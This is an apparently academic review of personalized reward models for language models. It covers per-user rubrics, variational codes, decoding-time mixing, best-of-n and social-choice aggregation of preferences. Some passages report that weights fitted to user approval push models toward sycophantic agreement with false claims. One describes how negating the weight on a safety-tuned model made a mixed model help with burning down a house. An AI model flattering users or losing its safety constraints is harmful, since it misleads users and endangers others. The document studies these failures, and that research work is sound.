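Some researchers replace the shared list with criteria written for each person. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (Qiu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced PARL, a method in which a language model reads some of a user's past writing and produces a list of yes-or-no criteria. The method keeps only the criteria that the user's texts consistently meet. A new text's score is the share of these criteria it meets. All criteria count equally, so people differ only in their dimensions.

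Without further training, the criteria tend to be generic, and good imitations of the user's writing also meet them. Qiu and colleagues therefore use reinforcement learning to reward criteria that the user's latest text meets better than models' imitations do. They then measure how often a text meets all the criteria. For each task, the table shows the better of their two main versions and compares its lead with that of an untrained model of the same size.

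| Task | User's own text | Best imitation | Lead in points | Lead without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 7.8 | −0.7 |
| News headlines | 80.4% | 75.0% | 5.4 | −1.2 |

Training raises the share of users for whom the method finds any usable criteria from between 49% and 75% to at least 99%, but the leads over the best imitation are still small. More importantly, the test measures whether criteria can identify a person's writing, which may differ from what that person wants to read. Someone who writes rambling reviews may want concise answers. Keeping only criteria that hold throughout the user's history also removes tastes that depend on the task, such as Alice's.

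PARL requires no comparisons from a new user, but it does require a collection of their writing. Users still share the trained model that writes their criteria, and this model also worked for new users in a product category absent from training. But users' scores are hard to compare because their criteria differ. If Grace's list has six criteria about formality and Hugo's has three about frankness, a score of 0.67 means something different for each of them. A developer can't tell which of them would give up more brevity for accuracy unless both lists contain the same criteria for brevity and accuracy.

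Personal criteria may also overlap more than they appear to. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models with no information about the user chose the response that matched the user's personal rubric 70–75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The paper attributes this to rubric items that overlap with general standards, such as clear structure. One item, "Communication with Supervisor", largely described ordinary professional etiquette. Shared dimensions would have covered much of such a rubric.

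### A code instead of weights

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL), which still learns from comparisons but drops the weighted sum. One network turns a user's answered pairs into a probability distribution over codes z, and another calculates a reward r(x,y,z) from a response and a code. Training makes the users' choices probable while keeping the distribution over codes close to a standard one. Because the second network is nonlinear, changing z can change what counts as respectful, the ideal length or the effect of warmth, as well as how much each one matters.

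Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on UltraFeedback with simulated users who each cared about one attribute, such as helpfulness or honesty. They gave the model two to eight of each user's answers.

| Simulated user types | Single reward | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Four | 53.5% | 61.5% |

The single reward does badly partly because the researchers removed pairs on which all the users agreed. The gain is also much smaller with four types of user than with two. These users don't need a nonlinear model, because someone who cares only about helpfulness has weights of (1, 0) on helpfulness and honesty, and someone who cares only about honesty has (0, 1). The results show that a network can identify a user's type from a few answers, but they don't show that the weighted sum was too restrictive.

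The codes also make people harder to compare. Poddar and colleagues found that different codes produced rewards on very different scales. To put users on a common scale, they replace each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer the response to others in a sample. This measures how often a response would win, but not how much of one quality the user would trade for another. Shared features at least let a developer calculate that trade-off on the same dimensions for everyone, whereas a change in the code z may affect one response through its length and another through its tone.

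In a later version, *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the code adjusts the response's embedding directly. The code has more influence when the user's answers give a clear signal and less when they don't, much as shrinkage limits personal weights when there are few answers.

### Can a larger schema absorb every objection?

Defenders of shared features can answer most of these problems by adding dimensions, such as sources for Finn, L² for Ines, and the product of warmth and correctness. Given McFadden and Train's theorem, this will almost always work, but it doesn't show whether a short list of dimensions is enough to describe real people's preferences.

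The need for more data is clearest when every user needs a personal weight on every dimension. Suppose a schema starts with eight dimensions and each weight takes five answers to estimate, slightly fewer than PReF had for each of its six dimensions. Each user would then have to give 40 answers.

| Schema | Weights per user | Answers per user |
|---|---|---|
| Eight dimensions | 8 | 40 |
| Adding a squared term for each | 16 | 80 |
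| Adding a product for every pair | 44 | 220 |
| Separate weights for five kinds of task | 220 | 1,100 |

Few people would answer 220 questions to set up a chatbot, let alone 1,100. PAL has the same difficulty, since Chen and colleagues found that using more prototypes required more comparisons from each new user. In their simulations, learning several ideal points could lower accuracy when each user supplied too little data.

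The defence works much better if people differ on only a few of the added dimensions. If almost everyone dislikes extreme lengths and wants plain words in an emergency, the population weights can represent both preferences, and new users need no extra questions. Shrinkage gives the same benefit on dimensions where people differ only slightly. A developer can therefore use a long schema, as long as most personal weights stay close to the population's.

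Tastes that require a personal score are harder to add to the schema. If Grace and Hugo find different jokes funny and no simpler shared qualities explain why, adding "funny to Hugo" means learning a whole function for one person. Katz and colleagues used 100 answers per driver to learn one such feature from four measurements of a car, and text is far more complicated. If Hugo can describe what he finds funny, having a language model score new jokes against his description may take fewer answers.

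## What happens when a model is steered by one user's weights?

Fitted weights only rank responses that already exist. To give Ana answers she likes better, a developer must get the language model to produce responses with a higher reward under her weights. The standard method requires a separate training run for each user, so a million users would need a million runs. Barreto and colleagues suggest that avoiding this may be the main reason to make the reward linear. With a linear reward, a developer can prepare the system once and supply each user's weights only when the system answers.

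### One model per dimension

When developers train a language model on a reward r, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the original model, π₀. Training maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution has a simple form:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β).

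The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Dividing the results by their total makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the developer trains one model for each dimension, so that π_k ∝ π₀ · exp(φ_k/β). Raising each model's probabilities to the power of the user's weight w_k and multiplying them gives

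Π π_k^(w_k) ∝ π₀^(Σ w_k) · exp(Σ w_k φ_k / β).

If the weights sum to one, the right-hand side is π₀ · exp(w·φ/β), which is exactly the model that training on the user's own reward would have produced. Eight training runs are then enough for any number of users. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general version that covers penalties other than the KL divergence.

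For example, suppose the original model is equally likely to produce the accurate response A and the short response B from the first example. With β at 0.5, the model tuned for accuracy produces A 60% of the time (odds of 1.49), and the one tuned for brevity produces it 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). For a user who weights accuracy and brevity equally, we multiply the two odds and take the square root, which gives odds of 0.61, or a 38% chance of A. Training directly on the average of the two scores gives the same result, because A's average score is 0.25 lower than B's and e^(−0.25/0.5) is also 0.61.

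Weights that don't sum to one need an extra factor of π₀^(1 − Σ w_k). Their size then matters too, because doubling all the weights has the same effect as halving β. A user who answers carelessly gets small weights and therefore responses close to the original model's, which seems reasonable. Eva, the nurse whose preferences are firm but lie outside φ, would get much the same responses.

### Why mixing token by token is approximate

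The product formula applies to whole responses, but a prompt has too many possible responses to list. Language models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so Shi and colleagues multiply the models' probabilities for each possible next token and choose the token with the highest product.

This shortcut, multiplying token by token, ignores what comes later in the reply. Suppose two models each start a reply with "Yes" half the time and "No" half the time. After "Yes", one model continues with an example 90% of the time and a warning 10% of the time, while the other does the reverse. After "No", both give the same explanation 90% of the time. With equal weights, the product over whole replies starts with "No" 62.5% of the time, because the models agree more on what follows "No". The token-by-token product starts with "No" 50% of the time.

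Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show the effect with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They combined its predictions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to try to get the names of physicists who also write. The token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy", since "a" is a likely next word after either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". Across 200 completions, the correlation with GPT-2's own probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is" was 0.96 for the whole-response product and 0.09 for the token-by-token product.

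Chan and colleagues reduce the error by generating many partial responses at once, repeatedly dropping those to which the combined models assign low probability and copying the rest. This converges to the exact product as the number of partial responses grows, but takes more computation. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their shortcut can make responses worse.

### Selecting, mixing and merging

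Mixing models in this way is one of three common methods. The simplest is best of n: the language model writes n candidates, φ scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest w·φ. If the candidates are A and B, Ana gets A and Ben gets B. Adding response C from the same example would give both of them C. The φ scores don't depend on the user, so when someone's weights change, the system only has to rank the same candidates again.

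Merging averages the parameters of the separately tuned models, using the user's weights, and runs the result as a single model. Answering then takes little compute, but averaging networks' parameters does not generally average their outputs. Suppose part of a network multiplies two parameters together. The pairs (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both give 6, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. Shi and colleagues point out that the attention layers in language models allow this kind of failure. Tuning all the models from the same original presumably makes such an extreme case unlikely.

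| Method | What the developer trains first | Work for each answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n | φ | Generating and scoring n responses | Can only return what the original model writes |
| Mixing | One model per dimension | Running every model for every token | Ignores how a response will continue |
| Merging | One model per dimension, from a common start | Running one model | The merged model may not follow the weighted reward |

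When Shi and colleagues gave equal weight to helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, mixing earned 12.8% more reward than merging. For the trade-off between harmlessness and humour, a model retrained on the weighted reward did better than mixing. Reward models scored these tests, so the results measure how well each method follows a reward rather than how much people like its outputs.

Best of n always picks the response in its pool that scores highest under the user's weights, but a user with rare tastes needs a large pool. If one response in a hundred suits the user, a pool of 40 contains one only about a third of the time.

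### How often steered answers win

Barreto and colleagues tested best of n with up to 40 candidates per prompt, 20 each from the 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2. They fitted 32 weights to 30 answers from each of 500 unseen simulated users, then compared the response with the highest personal reward to the one with the highest single reward. The personal choice was better for the user more often, and its share of wins grew with n. Some of that growth is automatic, because with only one candidate every comparison is a draw. The test's two strengths are that the candidates came from different models than the training responses did, and that the researchers could calculate each user's true score, so they didn't need a judge.

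Shenfeld and colleagues steered Qwen 2.5, a seven-billion-parameter model, as it wrote responses to the PRISM prompts. Language models judged the responses, giving the win rates described earlier of 76.7% for PReF after five answers from each user and 61.9% for the participants' own written instructions. PReF's win rate was also around 10% higher than that of a single reward for all users, so not all of the gain came from making responses better for everyone.

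The comparison with the written instructions gives PReF an advantage, because language models both supplied the answers used to fit its weights and judged the results, whereas the real people wrote the instructions. PReF may therefore have learned patterns specific to the simulation, which those people had no chance to learn.

Language models are also unreliable judges of personal taste. In *Personalized RewardBench*, the most accurate model, Gemini-3-Flash, chose the response that suited a particular user less than 76% of the time in every domain. *EXACT* (2026), which steers responses using named attributes, also uses Gemini-3-Flash to judge its win rates. If a judge were right 75% of the time and its errors were random, a method that truly won 80% of comparisons would appear to win only 65%. But errors that the judge shares with the steering method, such as mistaking a friendly tone for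 a good fit, would inflate the win rate.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, avoided such judges by comparing responses with text the users wrote themselves, such as headlines, tweets and reviews. They generated up to 64 candidates per prompt and measured how many word sequences each shared with the user's text. Always choosing the closest match gave the largest possible gain. General reward models achieved at most 23% of that gain, and under 12% on eight of the nine datasets. On long answers to questions, letting these models choose from more candidates never improved on a single sample.

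A small network learned to rank candidates for users from their past writing, and its choices kept improving as the pool of candidates grew. The network does not use a weighted sum of shared dimensions, so this is evidence for personal selection in general. Ma and colleagues also used it to adjust uncertain tokens during writing. For question answering and short texts, the results mostly matched those of choosing from two to four candidates, while requiring the model to write only one. Most of the gain still required a large pool. Some of the possible gain is luck, because one of 64 candidates will happen to use the user's exact words. People also may not want to read what they would have written.

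### Small errors become habits

Any method that searches for a high reward also selects for errors in the reward. Suppose a user cares about one dimension, with a weight of 1, and is indifferent to exclamation marks, but the fitted weights give exclamation marks 0.2. Let the candidates' scores on both dimensions be independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. If two otherwise equal responses differ by one standard deviation in exclamation marks, the false weight changes the predicted choice from 50% to 55%, which hardly anyone would notice. But if the user always receives the best of 40 candidates by the fitted weights, the chosen responses will average 0.42 standard deviations above the mean in exclamation marks, and about two thirds of them will have more exclamation marks than usual.

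An error of 0.2 is small, since the standard error in the earlier calculation for a single weight was still about 0.4 after 30 answers. If φ has seven irrelevant dimensions and each weight is off by 0.4, selection achieves only about 69% of the gain that correct weights would give, and the rest of its effect produces seven habits that nobody asked for.

Errors in the scorers can do more damage, because a larger search is more likely to find a response that they overrate. Suppose the warmth scorer overrates one response in fifty so badly that it beats every good one. The system then returns such a response about 10% of the time with five candidates and about 55% with 40. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The penalty β limits it in training, and generating fewer candidates limits it in best of n.

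Personal rewards offer another protection. PReF already calculates the uncertainty in each reward difference to choose its questions. A developer could use the same calculation to penalize uncertainty, rather than seek it, when choosing answers, by comparing each candidate with a default response and subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the candidate's advantage. New users would then get mostly default answers, and the steering would grow stronger as their weights became more certain.

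*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) shows how training enlarges a small bias in a scorer. The researchers had a language model write scoring rubrics for 20 desirable values, chosen because they seemed likely to make a judge reward flattery. For example, the supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views". The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each rubric and another on a rubric for the opposite value. They measured inappropriate agreement, meaning endorsement of a claim, preference or self-assessment that calls for correction.

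| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 |
| 250 | 1.1 |
| 500 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 |

By the end, all 20 rubrics had produced more inappropriate agreement than their opposites. With values picked at random, the effect went in both directions, so the experiment doesn't show that rubrics usually cause flattery.

### Weights learned from approval

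Flattery is a particular risk for personal weights because they come from what a user approves of. Jonas, a chemist, mostly asks about chemistry and is mostly right, so the responses that agree with him are usually the accurate ones, and he picks them. If φ scores both accuracy and agreement, it is hard to tell from his choices which one he values. He might get a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1.5 on agreement even if he values only accuracy.

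If the user makes a false claim, a response that endorses it might score 0.3 on accuracy and 1 on agreement, for a reward of 2.1 under his weights. A correction might score 0.9 on accuracy and 0 on agreement, for a reward of 1.8, so the system would endorse the mistake. A developer could replace agreement with a shared dimension that counts agreement only when the user is right, provided a scorer can tell whether he is.

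Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that approval favours agreement less than one might expect. They compared how often the chosen response was more agreeable with how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (choices by paid workers), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes by the public) and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user's claim was valid. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference therefore depends heavily on who is choosing and what the researchers ask them to do.

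These averages could hide large differences between people. The preference for agreement was stronger in conversations where the user seemed less open to disagreement. A single reward averages these users with everyone else. Personal weights could instead push the model hardest towards agreeing with the people who most need correcting.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested personalisation directly by giving 14 language models 3,298 messages designed to invite inappropriate agreement, with and without a paragraph describing the artificial user. The description raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points when it came immediately before the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different user had little effect, so the models were responding to details that fitted the message.

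Other experiments found exceptions. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked stored user profiles to more agreement, though not in Llama 4 Scout, and found that user context did not increase agreement in GPT 5.1. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), most of nine models gave more emotional support when they had personal information. Their judgements of blame in moral disputes did not change systematically, and they accepted the user's framing of the problem less often when giving personal advice. Perhaps personalisation changes the tone of an answer more reliably than its substance.

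All three studies gave the models information about the user as text, not as weights fitted to choices, so the risk may be different for fitted weights. A model can use a profile to infer what the user would like to hear, but it can't do this with a short list of weights. However, weights apply to every prompt, and a system optimises its responses for them directly. A written schema lets a developer see the weight on agreement and cap it.

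### Which weights should a user not control?

Because weights can be negative, a user can end up with a negative weight on accuracy, even without intending to. If a user dislikes jargon, φ doesn't score jargon, and the accurate responses were full of it, the dislike can make the weight on accuracy negative, much as Finn's taste for sources distorted another weight. Best of n would then favor false answers.

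Shi and colleagues show what a negative weight can do. They mixed a model tuned to be helpful with one tuned to be safe. Changing the weights from (1, 0) to (2, −1) lowered the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −12.0, and at (5, −4) it was −14.9. Helpfulness hardly changed between these settings. With the last weights, the mixed model answered a question about setting fire to a house. Nobody had trained a harmful model, because reversing the weight on a safe one was enough. (Merging the models with the same weights produced only the word "Start", over and over.)

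The simplest protection is to fix the weight on accuracy for everyone. This rules out a negative weight on accuracy, but other features can still make up for a false answer. For example, if the developer fixes the weight on accuracy at 4 and a user's weight on warmth is 3, a false answer can still score higher than a true one if it is warm enough.

| Response | Accuracy | Warmth | Reward | Meets a minimum accuracy of 0.8 |
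|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.2 | Yes |
| E | 0.6 | 0.9 | 5.1 | No |
| F | 0.8 | 0.6 | 5.0 | Yes |

The user's weights give the highest score to E, the warmest and least accurate response. A minimum accuracy of 0.8 excludes E, and the weights then rank F above D, so the user still influences the answer. A fixed weight on accuracy would give the same result only if it were above 4.5, or above 9 for a user whose weight on warmth was 6. No single fixed weight can stop warmth from outweighing accuracy for every user unless the developer also limits the size of the other weights.

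If a system requires a minimum accuracy score, every candidate response to a hard question may fall short. The developer has to decide whether the system should then refuse, admit uncertainty or return the most accurate response it has. Scoring errors also matter more near the threshold. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a response whose true accuracy is 0.7 passes a minimum of 0.8 about 16% of the time. Among 40 such responses, at least one will almost certainly pass if the errors are independent. The developer may need a higher threshold for larger pools, or a second scorer.

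A separate constraint uses a test outside the user's reward, such as a classifier that detects instructions for making weapons. The developer can reject every response that fails, or limit how often failures happen. In the second case, training maximises

w·φ − λ · (probability of failing the test),

and raises λ until failures are rare enough. Unlike a fixed weight, λ can rise for users whose other weights push harder against the limit. A limit on the average still allows occasional failures, so it suits mild faults better than dangerous ones. Best of n makes strict limits easy, because the system can discard candidates before ranking them. With mixing or merging, the system has to check the finished response and may have to write another.

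In 2024, Kirk and colleagues proposed that users should be able to personalise a model within limits set by governments and the model's providers. This leaves open how strict the limits should be, but there is a good case for making them wide. A developer's idea of accuracy or politeness may be mistaken, and the people most affected by strict limits are often those a single reward already serves badly. A novelist, for example, may want a character to say false things convincingly, and a grieving person may want comfort without advice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider agreement appropriate when it responds to a genuine preference or to an experience that deserves acknowledgement.

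Many of these cases don't require a negative weight on accuracy. φ can depend on the prompt, so it can score a novelist's dialogue by how well it serves the story. Harm to others is the stronger reason for a limit. Ana's weight on brevity affects only the answers she reads, but a negative weight on harmlessness can lead the model to help someone burn down a house.

Whether the user chose the weight also matters. Someone who turns down "corrects my mistakes" on a settings page has made a decision and can reverse it, but if the system inferred the same weight from their clicks, they may not know it exists. Developers could therefore let users set some weights by hand that the system is not allowed to infer, and ask users before applying an inferred weight that would make answers less accurate.

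## What is a shared reward when the weights differ?

Even a fully personalised system sometimes needs a single ranking of responses for everyone. A developer has to decide what to show a new user who has not given any feedback, and how to word a reply that many people will read.

"Shared" can mean three things here. Shared scores are the φ that every user has in common, and they don't specify how much each dimension counts. A population reward, w̄·φ, ranks every response, but its weights only summarize many people's choices statistically. An agreed reward is one that people have accepted through a procedure such as a vote or a negotiation. On Community Alignment, the population weights that Eldagla and colleagues fitted predicted people's choices fairly well, but that doesn't show that those people would accept the same weights as a rule for answering everyone.

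### What the scores settle without weights

Suppose every user gives accuracy, brevity and warmth positive weights. A response scoring (0.9, 0.9, 0.5) then beats both A, at (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), and B, at (0.7, 0.9, 0.4), for every user. It dominates them, meaning it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. When each of two responses leads on some dimension, as A and B do, some positive weights favour one and some favour the other, so we can't rank them from the scores alone.

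Dominance becomes rare as the number of dimensions grows. If the scores are independent, one of two random responses dominates the other 25% of the time with three dimensions, but less than 1% of the time with eight. Dominance also does not guarantee agreement if any user has a negative weight.

With some knowledge of people's weights, we can rank more pairs of responses. Response C, at (0.9, 0.8, 0.4), doesn't dominate A or B, but Ana and Ben both prefer it to either one. C also scores highest under any average of their weights, because its lead over A or B is then an average of its leads for Ana and Ben, which are both positive. A developer who can find a response like C doesn't have to decide between Ana and Ben.

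### Averaging Ana and Ben

If only A and B are available, the obvious solution is to average the weights. Ana's are (4, 0.5, 1) and Ben's are (2, 2, 1), so the average is (3, 1.25, 1). A's reward minus B's is then

3 × 0.2 − 1.25 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.1 = −0.175,

and B wins. Now suppose Ana has the same priorities but answers more consistently, so that her fitted weights are three times as large. The average becomes (7, 1.75, 2), the difference becomes +0.375, and A wins. Ana's favourite hasn't changed, and neither has the relative importance of the dimensions to her.

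Averaging the weights also averages the two people's reward differences, which are 0.55 for Ana and −0.90 for Ben. Multiplying Ana's weights by more than about 1.64 would make A win, so averaging assumes that one point of reward means the same for both people. This assumption needs to be justified, because a fitted weight combines how strongly a person prefers something with how consistently they choose it.

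### Harsanyi's case for adding up

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up people's utilities. He assumed that each person's preferences among gambles follow the axioms of expected utility, that society's preferences do too, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. He proved from these assumptions that society's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

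The proof starts from the indifference condition, which implies that an outcome's value to society can depend only on the list of individual utilities. A coin toss between two outcomes is worth the average of their values to each person, and the same must hold for society. Only a weighted sum of those utilities, plus a constant, meets this requirement for every such toss.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights in the sum. If we triple Ana's utilities and divide her weight by three, society's ranking stays the same. Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights, in which an impartial observer chooses as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. But that observer has to compare being Ana and receiving A with being Ben and receiving B, which is the comparison we were trying to justify.

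Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that society needn't treat gambles as individuals do. Suppose either Ana or another person can get the answer they want, but not both, and their total utility is the same either way. Always favouring Ana then scores the same as tossing a coin, though many people would consider the coin fairer. Amartya Sen questioned whether utilities inferred from gambles measure how well off people are, since they may only describe preferences. John Rawls objected that adding up utilities allows small gains for many people to outweigh a large loss for one.

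Harsanyi's utilities come from choices between gambles, but a reward model's user weights come from how consistently people choose between texts. His theorem gives no reason to count someone twice as much because they choose twice as consistently.

### What normalising does and doesn't solve

A developer can remove the effect of how consistently each user chooses by putting every user's weights on a common scale before averaging. If each person's weights must sum to one, Ana favors A by 0.10 and Ben favors B by 0.18, so B has the higher average reward. Tripling Ana's weights no longer changes the result, because the rescaling undoes it.

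But the result now depends on the units. If the developer divides all brevity scores by ten, Ana's raw weights sum to 10 and Ben's to 23. After normalising, A leads by 0.055 for Ana and B by 0.039 for Ben, so A wins even though no one's preferences have changed.

Another approach sets each person's worst available response to 0 and their best to 1. This removes the effect of units, but the outcome depends on which responses are available, even those that are nobody's favourite. With only A and B, Ana's and Ben's preferences are always equally strong, so the responses tie. If we add a version of A with a brevity score of 0, it becomes Ben's worst response. His preference for B over A shrinks from 1 to 0.69, while Ana's preference for A stays at 1, so A wins. If we instead add a less accurate version of B, scoring (0.5, 0.9, 0.4), Ana's preference shrinks and B wins.

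Normalising also removes real differences in how much people care. Someone who finds two answers almost equally good gets as much influence as someone for whom the choice is important. A developer might defend this as equal treatment, as in elections where everyone gets one vote, but it is a decision about fairness rather than a measure of welfare. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) make the weaker assumption that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1. This caps each person's influence without requiring everyone to use the full range.

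### What pooled choices compute

Most developers fit one reward to everyone's pooled choices rather than averaging weights. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the model's input, such as the identity of the person choosing.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth 10 points of reward to the 20% of users who need it and −1 to everyone else. The average is +1.2, but under the logistic formula users choose the response that mentions the grant only 42% of the time. The pooled model therefore gives that response a reward 0.34 lower than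 the one that omits it.

A mild preference shared by everyone would produce the same choices, as with the 51/49 split. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone, however many are collected.

With more than two responses, they show that the pooled model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. A response's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins against the other responses. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof for the case in which every response can have any reward and data are unlimited. When the loss is as low as possible, each response y satisfies

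average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = share of comparisons that y wins,

where z is a random competing response. The left side rises with r(y), so a response that wins more often must have a higher reward.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows how a shared reward can favour a response that nobody likes much, such as a medium-length summary when one third of readers want long summaries, one third want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones.

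| Summary | Reward for readers who like long | For readers who like short | For readers who like medium | Average | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 50.3% |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 | 49.8% |

The medium summary wins by only a tiny margin here because readers choose more consistently when their preferences are strong. If readers always picked the summary they liked better, the medium summary would win 67% of its comparisons and the others 42%. Such choices would show the order of each reader's preferences but not their strength. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, in this case, a response's Borda count is the average, over users, of its percentile in each user's ranking. Pooling the choices therefore normalises everyone's rewards, even if nobody decided to do so.

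Halpern and colleagues point out that Borda favours broadly acceptable responses over divisive ones. A developer may want that from a default answer, but it can also make a chatbot bland. Giving less influence to extreme preferences hurts the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The result also depends on which responses the developer shows people. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user, whose rewards for three responses are (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The second response has the highest average reward. It also has a higher Borda count than the first when the third makes up 2% of the responses that raters see, but not when that share is 4%. Adding many paraphrases of one answer can also change the rewards of others. Halpern and colleagues describe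 a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many near-duplicates, though someone has to define what counts as a near-duplicate.

The pooled reward also depends on what proportion of the choices each person supplies. If Ana supplies two thirds of them instead of half, A's share of wins rises from 46% to 52% and the pooled reward favours A.

Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose three raters rank X above Y above Z, and two rank Y above X above Z. Each rater gives two points to their first choice and one to their second, so X beats Y by 8 to 7. If the two who prefer Y falsely rank X last, Y wins by 7 to 6.

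### How much average utility can pooling lose?

Gölz and colleagues call the pooled reward the utility of a "mythical" user, and measure how poorly real users can fare when a method optimizes for that user. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user prefers x to y with probability σ(s(u(x) − u(y))), where s is the consistency of the user's choices.

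When each user makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

for some population. If s is 5, this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average. The worst-case distortion of Borda is at least about s when s is large, or roughly twice this minimum. If training must also keep the language model close to its original version, the distortion of standard RLHF can grow exponentially with s. These are worst cases, so the loss in an ordinary population may be much smaller.

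A rule called maximal lotteries reaches the minimum when s is large. It assigns each response a probability so that no other response or mixture of responses would beat the resulting mixture in a majority comparison on average.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Two of the three people prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Any ranking must contradict one of these majorities. The maximal lottery instead gives each response a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback applies this rule to language models by training a model against copies of itself.

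Keeping track of who made each choice also helps. Halpern and colleagues report that, in linear models and under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the distribution of user types. A shared-feature model goes further and estimates each user's weights, so it can identify the students who need the grant. But it can't determine how many points of their reward should equal one point of someone else's.

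### How pooling can overrule everyone

A shared reward should at least rank one response above another if everyone prefers the first. Social choice theorists call this condition Pareto optimality, or unanimity. Averaging people's weights satisfies it, and so does the Borda count. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that fitting a Bradley–Terry model can violate it when the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features. In this setting, which they call linear social choice, everyone scores responses on the same features with their own weights, but the shared reward may use only one set of weights.

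Suppose nine in ten users care only about accuracy and the rest care only about brevity. Each user always picks the response that scores higher on the dimension they care about, and the dataset contains every pair equally often.

| Response | Accuracy | Brevity | Reward from average weights (0.9, 0.1) | Reward fitted to pooled choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 2.07 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.08 |
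| 3 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.47 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.75 |

Response 3 is more accurate and briefer than response 4, so everyone prefers it. Nobody dislikes brevity, but the fitted reward ranks response 3 lower because the best-fitting weights are about 2.5 on accuracy and −1.9 on brevity.

The cause is the comparison between responses 1 and 2. Nine users in ten choose response 1, so the model needs a large difference in reward between the two. They differ by only 0.01 in accuracy but by 0.5 in brevity, so the easiest way to create that difference is a negative weight on brevity. The same weight then penalises response 3 for being brief. If every response could have its own reward, the model could separate 1 from 2 without affecting 3 and 4. The case also depends on people noticing a difference of 0.01 in accuracy every time. If their choices were noisier, a smaller difference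 in reward would fit them.

Ge and colleagues' proof uses six responses, in two groups of three that lie close together. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector and that correcting it restores the result.

As a remedy, Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule that fills the places in the ranking one at a time. It scores each response by how many others it beats in majority comparisons, and gives each place to the highest-scoring remaining response that some set of weights could put there. It considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. If some set of weights produces a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the rule chooses that ranking. But the rule requires the majority preference on every pair, and raters see only a small fraction of the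 pairs.

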